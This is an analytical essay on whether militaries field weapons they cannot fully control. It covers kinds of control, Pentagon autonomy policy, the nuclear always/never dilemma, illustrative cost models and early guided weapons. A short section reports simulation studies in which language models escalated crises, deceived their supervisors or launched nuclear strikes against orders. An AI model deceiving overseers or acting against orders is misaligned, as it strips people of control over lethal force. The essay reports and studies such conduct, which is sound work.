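# Whether armed forces adopt weapons they cannot fully control, and what history shows

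## What human control over a weapon consists of

Human control over a weapon consists of the decisions people make before they release it, how well they can foresee what it will do, and any power they keep over it afterwards. The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. Since 2014, governments have debated the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

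Some people argue that armed forces value control too highly to field weapons that might escape it. Others answer that armed forces have fielded such weapons for a century, whenever range, speed or jamming (drowning out or imitating the radio signals that a weapon obeys) made control difficult. The arms-control writer Michael Klare warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019) that rivalry could push states to field robotic weapons before anyone had established their limits. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives evidence for both views in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that the Pentagon has scrapped promising weapons because it judged them too risky, and also that American forces have for decades let weapons finish an attack on their own.

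Both statements can be true, because "control" can mean several things. Armies still use rifles even though, as an essay from the Hoover Institution points out, nobody controls a bullet once someone has pulled the trigger.

### Four kinds of control

Authorisation before release is the decision to let a weapon go. That decision may belong to a rifleman acting under orders or to a head of state. For nuclear weapons, a coded lock called a permissive action link can prevent anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation. A person can still authorise the release of a highly automated weapon. Scharre and Sayler (2016) describe future autonomous weapons that people would program and launch, and that would then choose their own targets over a wide area.

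Target selection is the choice of the particular object to attack. A person can authorise an attack without making that choice. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), written for the UN talks, lists uses of autonomy that include engaging specific targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. In such cases, people still choose the moment, and usually the area and type of target.

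Predictability is how well the people who release a weapon can foresee what it will do and what it will hit. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment, a fair guide to what makes their behaviour hard to foresee. Time and geography are connected. Work describes a US anti-ship missile of the 1980s that flew to an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship with speed *v* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. At 30 knots, that is about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour and four times as much after an hour. The missile might meet any other vessel in that circle.

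Weapons with no autonomy can also be unpredictable. According to Work's figures, half the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the target, even though people chose the targets.

Post-launch control is the ability to redirect, abort or destroy a weapon after its release. Exercising it at a distance requires a signal, which an enemy can jam. A self-destruct device, which destroys a weapon after a set time, a miss or a fault, works without a signal. It makes the weapon more predictable but does not increase post-launch control, because it doesn't let anyone intervene after release.

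Five weapons, each in its ordinary form, score as follows.

| Weapon | Authorisation before release | Target selection | Predictability | Post-launch control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Full | By a person | High at normal range | None |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Full, behind coded locks | By a person, before launch | High | None |
| Fire-and-forget missile (homes on a chosen target with no further input) | Full | By a person | Fairly high; lower if other objects enter the seeker's view | None |
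| Anchored mine | Full, at the time of laying | By the mine: whatever sets it off | High for place, low for victim and date | None |
| Loitering munition that picks its own target (an armed drone that circles until it finds one) | Full | By the munition, within an area and a type of target that people set | Falls as search time and area grow | None without a radio link; with one, only while the link holds |

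Authorisation is full in every row of the table, but post-launch control is missing from nearly all of them. So the claim that armed forces insist on control cannot mean post-launch control, which infantry have never had over bullets. The opposing claim, that armed forces adopt weapons they cannot fully control, must also specify the kind of control. A ballistic missile that nobody can recall is evidence that an air force will give up post-launch control. It is little evidence of whether the same air force would let a weapon choose its targets, because people chose the missile's target and could foresee fairly well where it would land.

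How predictable a mine is depends on its design and surroundings. CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of the Cold War, selected its own targets but was still predictable. It released a homing torpedo and responded only to submarines, not surface ships. According to Work, the risk of an unintended engagement (an attack on something the operator did not mean to attack) was extremely low because no civilian objects moved at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

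With other weapons, operators give up target selection but keep the power to intervene. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, can open fire by itself, but Klare notes that operators are always there to take over. This makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Operators can stop the gun from firing, but they cannot stop shells already in the air.

Losing control of a weapon after launch matters more the longer the weapon takes to strike. A bullet arrives almost at once, an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and a mine may wait for years. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks, gives the example of a ceasefire that the parties negotiate after a commander has authorised an attack. If the weapon then strikes the authorised target, the paper counts the strike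 as unintended, even though the weapon would have done exactly what its operators foresaw. Only an abort signal, or a time limit that ran out early enough, could have prevented the attack.

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) bases its definitions on target selection. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

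A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a type of tank. A weapon sent against the tank column on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

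Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous only if their crews follow tactics that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The rule about groups broadens the category further. Work describes a US bomb, the CBU-105, that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, where each submunition finds its own target. He classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but acknowledges that some readers of the directive disagree. They have a point, since no person chose the individual vehicle that each submunition hits.

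The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. This excludes two of the five weapons in the table, the bullet and the mine, and means that CAPTOR is officially not an autonomous weapon, although it behaved like one. Most autonomous weapons that the directive covers need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the review if they target equipment and not people.

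The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require that a person be able to intervene at every moment. The United States paper of 2018 explains that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, setting or function, and that a machine can hit incoming missiles with a speed and accuracy that no gunner could match. It also distinguishes judgement from control. An operator who controls every function of a weapon, but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends, exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, and hands it back once the danger has passed, briefly takes control from the pilot but does what any pilot would want.

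Work also objects on practical grounds to requiring a person to approve or abort each attack. The CBU-105's submunitions attack within seconds of release, so the rule would require 40 operators for one bomb. He argues that nobody has set such a standard for unguided weapons, and that commanders who faced it might go back to those weapons and cause more damage around the target.

The argument that a person would be too slow to help after launch is convincing for a weapon that finishes its task in seconds. It is much less convincing for one that searches for a long time, because an operator could then act. Work in effect concedes this when he discusses LOCAAS, a small US missile designed to hunt for mobile launchers over 62 square miles. He writes that a data link could have dealt with the risk of unintended engagements but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Unlike a person's slowness,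 a link's expense or vulnerability to attack leaves armed forces a choice about whether to keep control after launch.

The department still provides for some intervention. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else end the attack or get new input from an operator. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is trust in its performance. They read the same rule in the 2012 version as direct control within a policy that otherwise relies on design and testing. That seems right for only half of the rule, because a weapon can also comply by ending the attack without an operator. The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive incorporates, go further and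 call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. They do not specify whether this applies to a munition already in flight.

Work and the US delegation were both defending American policy, which is a reason for caution. But "meaningful human control", a standard that many campaigners prefer, does not plainly require recall either. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) drew on what advocates of the standard say and how forces use weapons today, and concluded that it has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully; and the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, make control effective. A ballistic missile crew could meet all three without being able to recall the missile. Even supporters of the standard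 have not settled what it should contain, as Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. In July 2026, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What counts as adoption, and how anyone would know

Armed forces research and test many weapons that they never field. The Department of Defense defines fielding as placing a weapon in operational use or making it available for such use, as opposed to using it in tests, exercises or experiments. Prototypes count if troops use them operationally. It makes sense to treat fielding as adoption, because a force that fields a weapon has accepted the risks to its own people and to bystanders. LOCAAS passed its tests but was never fielded. The anti-ship missile that searched for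 its target was fielded but never used in combat, while the CBU-105 entered service in 1999 and US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. Combat use is stronger evidence of willingness than fielding alone, since a force can field a weapon with an automatic mode and forbid its crews to switch it on.

Archives provide the best evidence of motive. Minutes and requirements documents record what officials knew when they accepted or refused a weapon, although officials write with later readers in mind and recent files stay closed. Engineering choices are harder to fake. A destruct receiver adds weight and expense, so its presence or absence is evidence of a force's priorities, though a force may omit one for several reasons, including cost, reliability and fear that an enemy would send the destruct signal. Accident reports show how control failed and whether the force kept the weapon afterwards, but they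 give no failure rate without a count of uneventful uses. An organisation that intends to keep a weapon may also be tempted to draw convenient lessons from its accidents. From studies of accidents such as Patriot air-defence missiles shooting down friendly aircraft, the United States concluded that operator error is often to blame and that better training could prevent such mistakes.

Procurement comparisons compare a weapon that a service bought with one it rejected. They record actual spending decisions, but the two weapons usually differ in price and range as well as in control. Surveys can isolate the effect of control by changing one feature of an imaginary weapon at a time, though the officers who answer face no consequences for their choices. Observation of current wars shows what forces do under pressure, but a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether the operator or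 the drone picked the truck. Public rules do not settle which of them did. Firlej and Taeihagh relied on published documents and admit that classified rules of engagement may contain more detail about what operators must do.

The main bias in nearly all of this evidence is that cancelled and secret programmes leave fewer records than fielded ones. A weapon in service generates manuals, training courses, budget lines and eventually accidents. A weapon that a general stopped early may appear in only one budget entry, and a proposal that an officer dismissed in conversation leaves no record. Historians will therefore tend to undercount refusals and make armed forces look more willing to adopt weapons they could not fully control than they were.

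Secrecy has the opposite effect when it hides weapons already in service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior US defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. A Bloomberg story, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, although the doctrine is unclassified. Nobody outside government knows how large either gap is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Congress has ordered yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but they go to the defence committees.

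## Arguments that armed forces will refuse, or accept, weapons they cannot fully control

The debate is about how much officers will give up to keep control of their weapons; few people in the debate think they want to lose it. The case for refusal is that a weapon that might escape control threatens the people who would have to buy it, command it and fight beside it, so they will turn it down. Those who expect acceptance argue that an enemy can make a controllable weapon useless, and that officers will then take one they cannot fully control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy, expects military institutions to resist losing control but fears that competition will wear down their resistance.

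### The case for refusal

Commanders answer for what their weapons hit, which gives them good reason to refuse a weapon whose actions they can neither foresee nor stop. But Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) pointed out that if an autonomous weapon did something unexpected, its operators could sometimes fairly claim that they never intended it. Responsibility for choosing targets would then lie with engineers and programmers. Campaigners call this an accountability gap and count it as a reason for a ban. The gap also makes refusal less likely, because an officer who can blame the software has less reason to reject the weapon. The argument for refusal works only if a service holds commanders responsible for whatever a weapon does after they release it, as navies hold a captain responsible for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep.

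A more selfish reason for refusal is that an unreliable weapon endangers its own side. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. The crews had physical access to the system and could disable it before it did more harm. A Defense One article argued that a malfunctioning or hacked weapon with nobody in reach could go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it. A software kill switch would help only if the radio link worked and the weapon still responded to commands. Copies of a program also share its faults, so a whole fleet could make a mistake that one tired gunner would make once. The article compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes.

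*Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers both the probability of losing control and the consequences. It compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones because war is dangerous whatever the weapon.

The Patriot case is a difficulty for the argument that armed forces will refuse weapons they cannot fully control. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts Army investigators' finding that, in both incidents, people had the final decision to fire and trusted false signals from their automated radar. The investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's judgement to a machine that is usually right. People can also be too distrustful. In experiments the paper cites,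 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster when it erred. The argument for refusal requires this distrust to be stronger than automation bias. Among the Patriot crews it was not, and the Army kept the weapon and trained its operators on such scenarios.

Armed forces are also hierarchies that depend on orders. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) writes that militaries want trusted systems and effective control over their own forces. They often insist on equipment that survives harsher conditions than commercial products do, even if it is heavier or harder to use. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior American officers talk about keeping people "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, although official policy doesn't require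 it.

But the people at the top of a hierarchy can have their own reasons for liking machines. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because, unlike human soldiers, they cannot refuse an illegal order. *I'm afraid I can't do that*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a weapon able to refuse would undercut the human control that governments promise. A ruler who distrusts the generals may prefer a weapon that cannot refuse. The premise about hierarchy therefore counts against weapons that behave unpredictably, but much less against weapons that reliably choose the sort of target their owner wants.

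Law and professional identity also push armed forces towards refusal, though probably less strongly. The World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018) notes that states that develop weapons responsibly already control procurement in many ways, often under national policies stricter than international law. These controls are reassuring only about those states. Professional identity should matter more widely. According to Defense One, the crossbow, firearms and missiles changed how combatants fought, but combatants still decided when and how to use force. With an autonomous weapon, they would decide only whether to deploy it. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaigning document, says members of the military are among the most vocal advocates of human control.

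However, professional identity has not always kept armed forces from adopting new weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that cavalry officers were not keen on tanks, and he thinks armed forces eventually adopt what works on the battlefield.

### The case for acceptance

Even careful officers might accept weapons they cannot fully control when control is hard to maintain. Jamming, which drone crews in Ukraine face, is the clearest example. Water also blocks most radio signals, even without jamming. A force that cannot rely on its links can tolerate the failures, pay to protect the links, or let the weapon finish the attack on its own. The enemy also chooses how much to jam, so the more a force depends on its links, the more the enemy gains by attacking them.

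Events can move too fast for an operator to be useful even when the link works, as in missile defence. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper on whether people should control such weapons or certify them in advance, says that people under time pressure also tend to overlook relevant information. According to Defense One, at least 30 countries had defences with supervised autonomous modes by 2015.

Scharre worries that the same logic could spread from defending a single ship to running whole campaigns. If one side automates to react faster, the other must automate too or react late, and both may end up less safe. Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that decided faster, even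 if they decided badly. Stock traders had a similar race, and regulators responded with automatic halts when prices moved too quickly, but states at war have no regulator to step in. Still, the wider argument about speed is mostly conjecture. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such a war might be several decades away, and that forces have not widely used the automatic modes of their existing defences in conflicts.

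Fear of a rival can lead armed forces to adopt a weapon even when it brings little advantage. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas made soldiers on both sides suffer more and gave neither side a significant advantage. Armies also adopted it even though they could not steer it, since gas drifts with the wind.

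He doubts that current rivalry over military AI is an arms race in the scholarly sense. In past races, defence budgets grew by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. One estimate put US defence spending on AI in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the defence budget. He is concerned about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which forces skip tests to field a system first. Believing that they are in a race would be enough to make them do this, regardless of how much they spend.

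The Future of Life Institute makes the stronger claim that military advantage depends on autonomous weapons behaving unpredictably, especially when they meet one another. This seems to confuse being unpredictable to the enemy with being unpredictable to the commander, who wants to surprise the enemy but has every reason to want to know what the weapon will do.

Unmanned and long-range weapons also move danger away from the people who use them. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, connects the American preference for long-range precision weapons with a well-documented aversion to casualties. Precision can also spare bystanders, so protecting soldiers does not always endanger others. But when a weapon goes wrong hundreds of miles from its owner's troops, it rarely harms the people who chose it. Armed forces therefore have less selfish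 reason to refuse a weapon the farther from their own troops it is used.

#### Dangers that nobody has discovered yet

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks that armed forces will lose control of technologies without deciding to accept the loss. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, he grants that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority, since superiority deters attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. He argues that interactions between complex, opaque and new technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. Inventions also spread, often to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and every new user adds interactions.

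Danzig concludes that the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates a number of times, and that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Once a force depends on a technology, restoring control may be extremely expensive or impossible, as the insecurity of computer networks shows. He therefore wants designers to plan for failure from the start, and he wants the United States to help even its opponents keep control of their systems.

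Danzig also considers a human in the loop to be of "little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), which reports his views, describes military operators as often newly trained 18-year-olds, or officers who change jobs too quickly to become experts. If this is right, a force could insist on human approval and believe it had refused an uncontrollable weapon while fielding one. But Danzig's argument applies to nearly every complex technology, so it cannot explain why a force would buy one weapon and cancel another.

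Scharre gives figures on how much danger armed forces will tolerate for something they want. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000, but development continued. Scharre adds that nobody decided in advance that the aircraft was worth 30 deaths, because people testing new technology do not know its accident rate.

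These deaths weaken the premise that armed forces reject whatever endangers their own people. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because a malfunctioning Osprey does not search for targets to attack, as a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could. Scharre mentions an exception in a note. The US Navy's submarine service has an extremely low accident rate because of its strict procedures, so armed forces can evidently maintain a high standard of safety when they decide to.

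Optimism about new weapons makes their dangers harder to see. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this optimism to ordinary cognitive biases, the American military's "can-do" culture, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. In 1966 the US secretary of the Army announced that engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. The only site to result from this work opened in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it would work against a large attack. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, warned that militaries may concentrate on developing a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely. But optimism does not always lead to adoption. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun and cancelled it in 2021.

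### The always/never dilemma

The two arguments conflict most sharply over nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires a nuclear weapon to always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents and near-accidents, concludes that political leaders asked the military to do the impossible. Commanders had to be able to strike at a moment's notice, even after a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch.

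A safeguard against unauthorized use can also block authorized use, because it cannot perfectly distinguish a legitimate order from a false one. A permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters a code, stops a loyal officer as well as a rogue one if the code never arrives. Leaders can hand out the codes in advance, but then they must trust everyone who holds them. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the same conflict across a whole arsenal. Weapons on instant or automatic alert are more likely to go off inadvertently, while those with many safeguards are more likely to be lost to an enemy attack before they can be used.

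A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how a measure for one demand weakens the other. Suppose that a receiver misses a genuine launch order once in 100 times and mistakes noise for an order once in 1,000. Engineers can combine receivers in several ways:

| Arrangement | Misses a genuine order | Accepts a false order |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two receivers, both must agree | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
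| Two receivers, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Three receivers, any two must agree | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

Using two receivers improves one figure but worsens the other, while using three improves both. Engineers can therefore reduce the trade-off if someone pays for the extra equipment. However, the calculation assumes that the receivers fail independently, and receivers running the same faulty software would fail together.

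Scharre told 80,000 Hours that automation might make nuclear forces more reliable and safer, for instance by giving leaders better warning and more time. He worries most about situations the programmers did not foresee. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because the system was new and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a malfunction, whereas an automatic system would have done whatever its program required.

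Whether a state accepts less control over its nuclear weapons may depend on how likely it thinks they are to survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state confident of its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has little to gain from automation and would still risk accidents, while a state that doubts its weapons would survive has more to gain. Such a state might automate its early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on unmanned craft that can stay out longer, let delivery vehicles select some targets, or make launch itself more automatic. They cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, reportedly a semi-automatic means of retaliation, as a sign that some states weigh these risks differently.

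They expected the United States, with its secure arsenal, to prefer its existing systems. In 2019 they also thought it unlikely that cautious government bureaucracies would lead in applying machine learning to nuclear operations. Their theory is useful because it predicts differences between states, but it is hard to test because there are few nuclear states and all of them keep secrets.

The demands that a weapon always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise are less strict for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. If a conventional missile fails to fire, one target may survive, and if it fires when it shouldn't, it may kill people without starting a nuclear war. Armed forces can therefore more readily accept one risk to reduce the other, so their caution about nuclear launch is a poor guide to how cautious they will be about drones.

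### Does the case for refusal cover general AI systems?

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have applied these arguments to general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models. According to the Republic of Agora (2025), good average performance is not enough in nuclear command, where decision-makers need assurances about the worst a system could do. General-purpose models do badly by that standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast them with missiles. Inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but no equivalent measurement detects harmful behaviour in an AI model before it happens. A force that refused everything it could not verify would keep such models away from weapons.

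Experiments with language models have also produced alarming results. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 more recent models and found that some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. How a model plays a role in a text simulation is weak evidence of how a tested military system would behave, and developers have since released newer models.

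AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that states will keep refusing to give AI control over nuclear launch. An enemy could manipulate the data that such a system receives, and there are no nuclear wars to train it on. US law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Because laws can change, the commentary relies mainly on the political argument that elected leaders would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power with anyone or anything. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none concerned nuclear decisions. Militaries also have little need for AI in these decisions, because nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen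 in advance.

This argument is persuasive about the formal decision to launch, but less so about what leads up to it. The same commentary warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A leader with five minutes would still make the decision, but might depend entirely on a machine's account of what was happening. Published requests also cannot rule out secret ones. And leaders who guard their power jealously may still prefer automatic retaliation to none at all, which is the situation Horowitz and his co-authors had in mind.

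The commentary's reasoning favours adoption in conventional war, because forces must find many moving targets quickly. Fujimoto and Benz expect companies to add general models to existing military tools through partnerships between AI developers and defence contractors. Such a model may first summarise reports, then rank targets, and eventually propose attacks for a busy officer to approve. The officer still authorises each attack, but in practice the software selects the targets. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that having a person in front of the machine gives a false sense of security in such cases. The case for refusal assumes that somebody notices when control passes to a machine and can say no, but there may be no such moment if a general assistant gains one task at a time.

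### When giving up the link pays: an example with invented numbers

A force has to choose between a linked weapon, which an operator guides by radio, and an autonomous weapon, which needs no link. Jamming defeats the linked weapon with probability *j*. Destroying the target is worth *V*.

The linked weapon succeeds with probability 1 − *j* and does no harm when it fails, so its expected value is (1 − *j*)*V*. The autonomous weapon succeeds with probability 0.6 and hits a wrong target with probability 0.05, at a cost of 4*V*. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Its net value is

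0.6*V* − (0.05 × 4*V*) = 0.4*V*.

The force does better with the autonomous weapon when 0.4*V* is greater than (1 − *j*)*V*, or when *j* exceeds 0.6. If jamming defeats half of all linked attacks, the force should keep the link, because 0.5*V* is more than 0.4*V*. If jamming defeats 70% of them, the link is worth only 0.3*V* and the force should give it up, even if its officers value control just as much as in the first case.

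If the force counts only a share *s* of the cost of its errors, the autonomous weapon is worth (0.6 − 0.2*s*)*V* to it, and the threshold becomes *j* = 0.4 + 0.2*s*. The threshold also changes if the force misjudges how often errors happen, or if the errors harm its own people.

| What the force counts | Value it puts on the autonomous weapon | It prefers that weapon once *j* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
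| The full cost of errors | 0.40*V* | 0.60 |
| Half the cost, because others bear the rest | 0.50*V* | 0.50 |
| None of the cost | 0.60*V* | 0.40 |
| The full cost, but it believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 5% | 0.56*V* | 0.44 |
| Errors that kill its own troops, at a cost of 10*V* each | 0.10*V* | 0.90 |

A force that ignores harm to others chooses the weapon that serves it best, but bystanders suffer the harm. A force that underestimates the error rate harms itself. At *j* = 0.5 it expects 0.56*V* from the autonomous weapon but receives 0.4*V*, less than the 0.5*V* it would have had from the linked one. When errors kill its own troops, the force keeps the linked weapon until jamming is almost total. If the harm from an error exceeded 12*V*, the autonomous weapon would have negative value and no amount of jamming would justify it. Those who predict refusal in effect believe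 that errors do great harm and that commanders count all of it. Those who predict acceptance believe that *j* is high, or that commanders count only part of the harm.

Averages also leave out the risk that many weapons fail together. Over 100 launches, a 5% error rate means about five wrong hits, with a total loss of 20*V*. If there is instead a 5% chance that a shared fault sends all 100 weapons to wrong targets, the average loss is still 20*V*, but the force has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 400*V* at once. A commander who could absorb five errors might not survive a hundred, and could reasonably refuse the weapon even though its average value is the same. Worst-case assurances therefore matter a great deal to the argument that armed forces will refuse such weapons.

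A force could also combine the two weapons. A weapon that follows commands sent over its link when it can, and attacks alone when the link fails, is worth (1 − *j*)*V* + 0.4*jV*, more than either of the others at any level of jamming short of total. The force would then have to decide whether the weapon should attack or abort when the link fails, and in this example it should let the weapon attack even if jamming is rare. This result depends on the combination costing nothing extra and on the weapon recognising a false signal, and neither is safe to assume.

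### What each case predicts

Both cases are compatible with ballistic missiles, whose crews give up recall but not predictability. Both also allow a force to release target-seeking weapons where it is confident that only enemies are present. They make different predictions about the following:

| Evidence | Case for refusal | Case for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions | Officials cancel or restrict weapons that did well in tests, and give loss of control as the reason | Officials treat loss of control as a price worth paying for range, speed or resistance to jamming |
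| Engineering | Designers include abort and destruct features even at a cost in weight or reliability | Designers omit the features when they are costly or give the enemy a way to interfere |
| Accidents | The force withdraws or restricts a weapon after an unintended engagement | The force retrains its crews and keeps the weapon |
| Victims of errors | Law and professional identity keep the rules strict even where only bystanders are at risk | Rules loosen as the weapon operates further from the force's own troops |
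| Officers' preferences | Officers choose the more controllable weapon even when it performs worse | Officers give up control once the difference in performance is large enough |
| Rivalry and war | Rules and testing survive heavy jamming and a rival's head start | Rules loosen and testing shortens |
| Nuclear forces | States keep people in charge of launch even when they fear for their arsenals | States that fear for their arsenals automate more |

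Wartime evidence should count for more than peacetime evidence, because in peacetime nobody is jamming the links and a force loses little by refusing autonomous weapons. In the example, a force that expected jamming to defeat one linked weapon in ten would reject the autonomous weapon, but it would adopt the weapon if it expected jamming to defeat seven in ten. A peacetime cancellation is therefore consistent with both arguments. A force that went on refusing while jamming defeated most of its linked weapons would be much better evidence that armed forces put control first.

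## Guided bombs, flying bombs and homing torpedoes, 1917 to 1950

The earliest pilotless aircraft had no link to the people who launched them. In 1916 and 1917 the Hewitt-Sperry Automatic Airplane, an American prototype meant to fly to a target and dive into it, made several short test flights. According to Monash University's *The 'Aerial Target' and 'Aerial Torpedo' in the USA*, US Army representatives watched a flight in November 1917 and started a similar project. Companies built 20 complete aircraft for it, but the First World War ended before any saw combat. Naval Aviation News' *Armed Robots* (1973) calls the flying bomb the "never never weapon" of that war.

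After the armistice the US Navy moved towards weapons it could control more fully. Short of money, it cancelled a gyroscope-guided flying bomb that had failed in two of its three flights in 1920 and 1921. Flight Journal reports that interest then shifted to radio control. By November 1923 a seaplane carrying a control set with a range of about ten miles had made 33 successful flights.

Engineers already knew that an enemy might interfere with the signal. In October 1914 the USS Dolphin tried to take over a radio-controlled boat by transmitting on one frequency after another, but had no effect until the boat was within 250 feet. At that distance the boat could have locked its steering or switched to seeking the ship by itself. The idea of a weapon that an operator controls until the link fails, and that then completes its attack by itself, is therefore older than any guided bomb. During the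 First World War the German navy tried another solution, testing torpedo-carrying gliders that an operator steered through trailing wires, but it never used them in combat, according to AirVectors' *Smart Munitions of World War 2*.

### Steering by radio: the Hs 293 and the Fritz X

Command guidance, or steering a weapon in flight by signals from outside it, became a serious threat to ships in the summer of 1943. German bombers released the Hs 293, a winged bomb with a rocket motor, three to five miles from its target. The Fritz X had no motor and was meant to pierce armour. Cox's *Fritz X* (2018) describes bombers dropping it from above 18,000 feet. With both weapons, an operator in the bomber watched a flare or light in the weapon's tail and used a joystick to keep it lined up with the ship.

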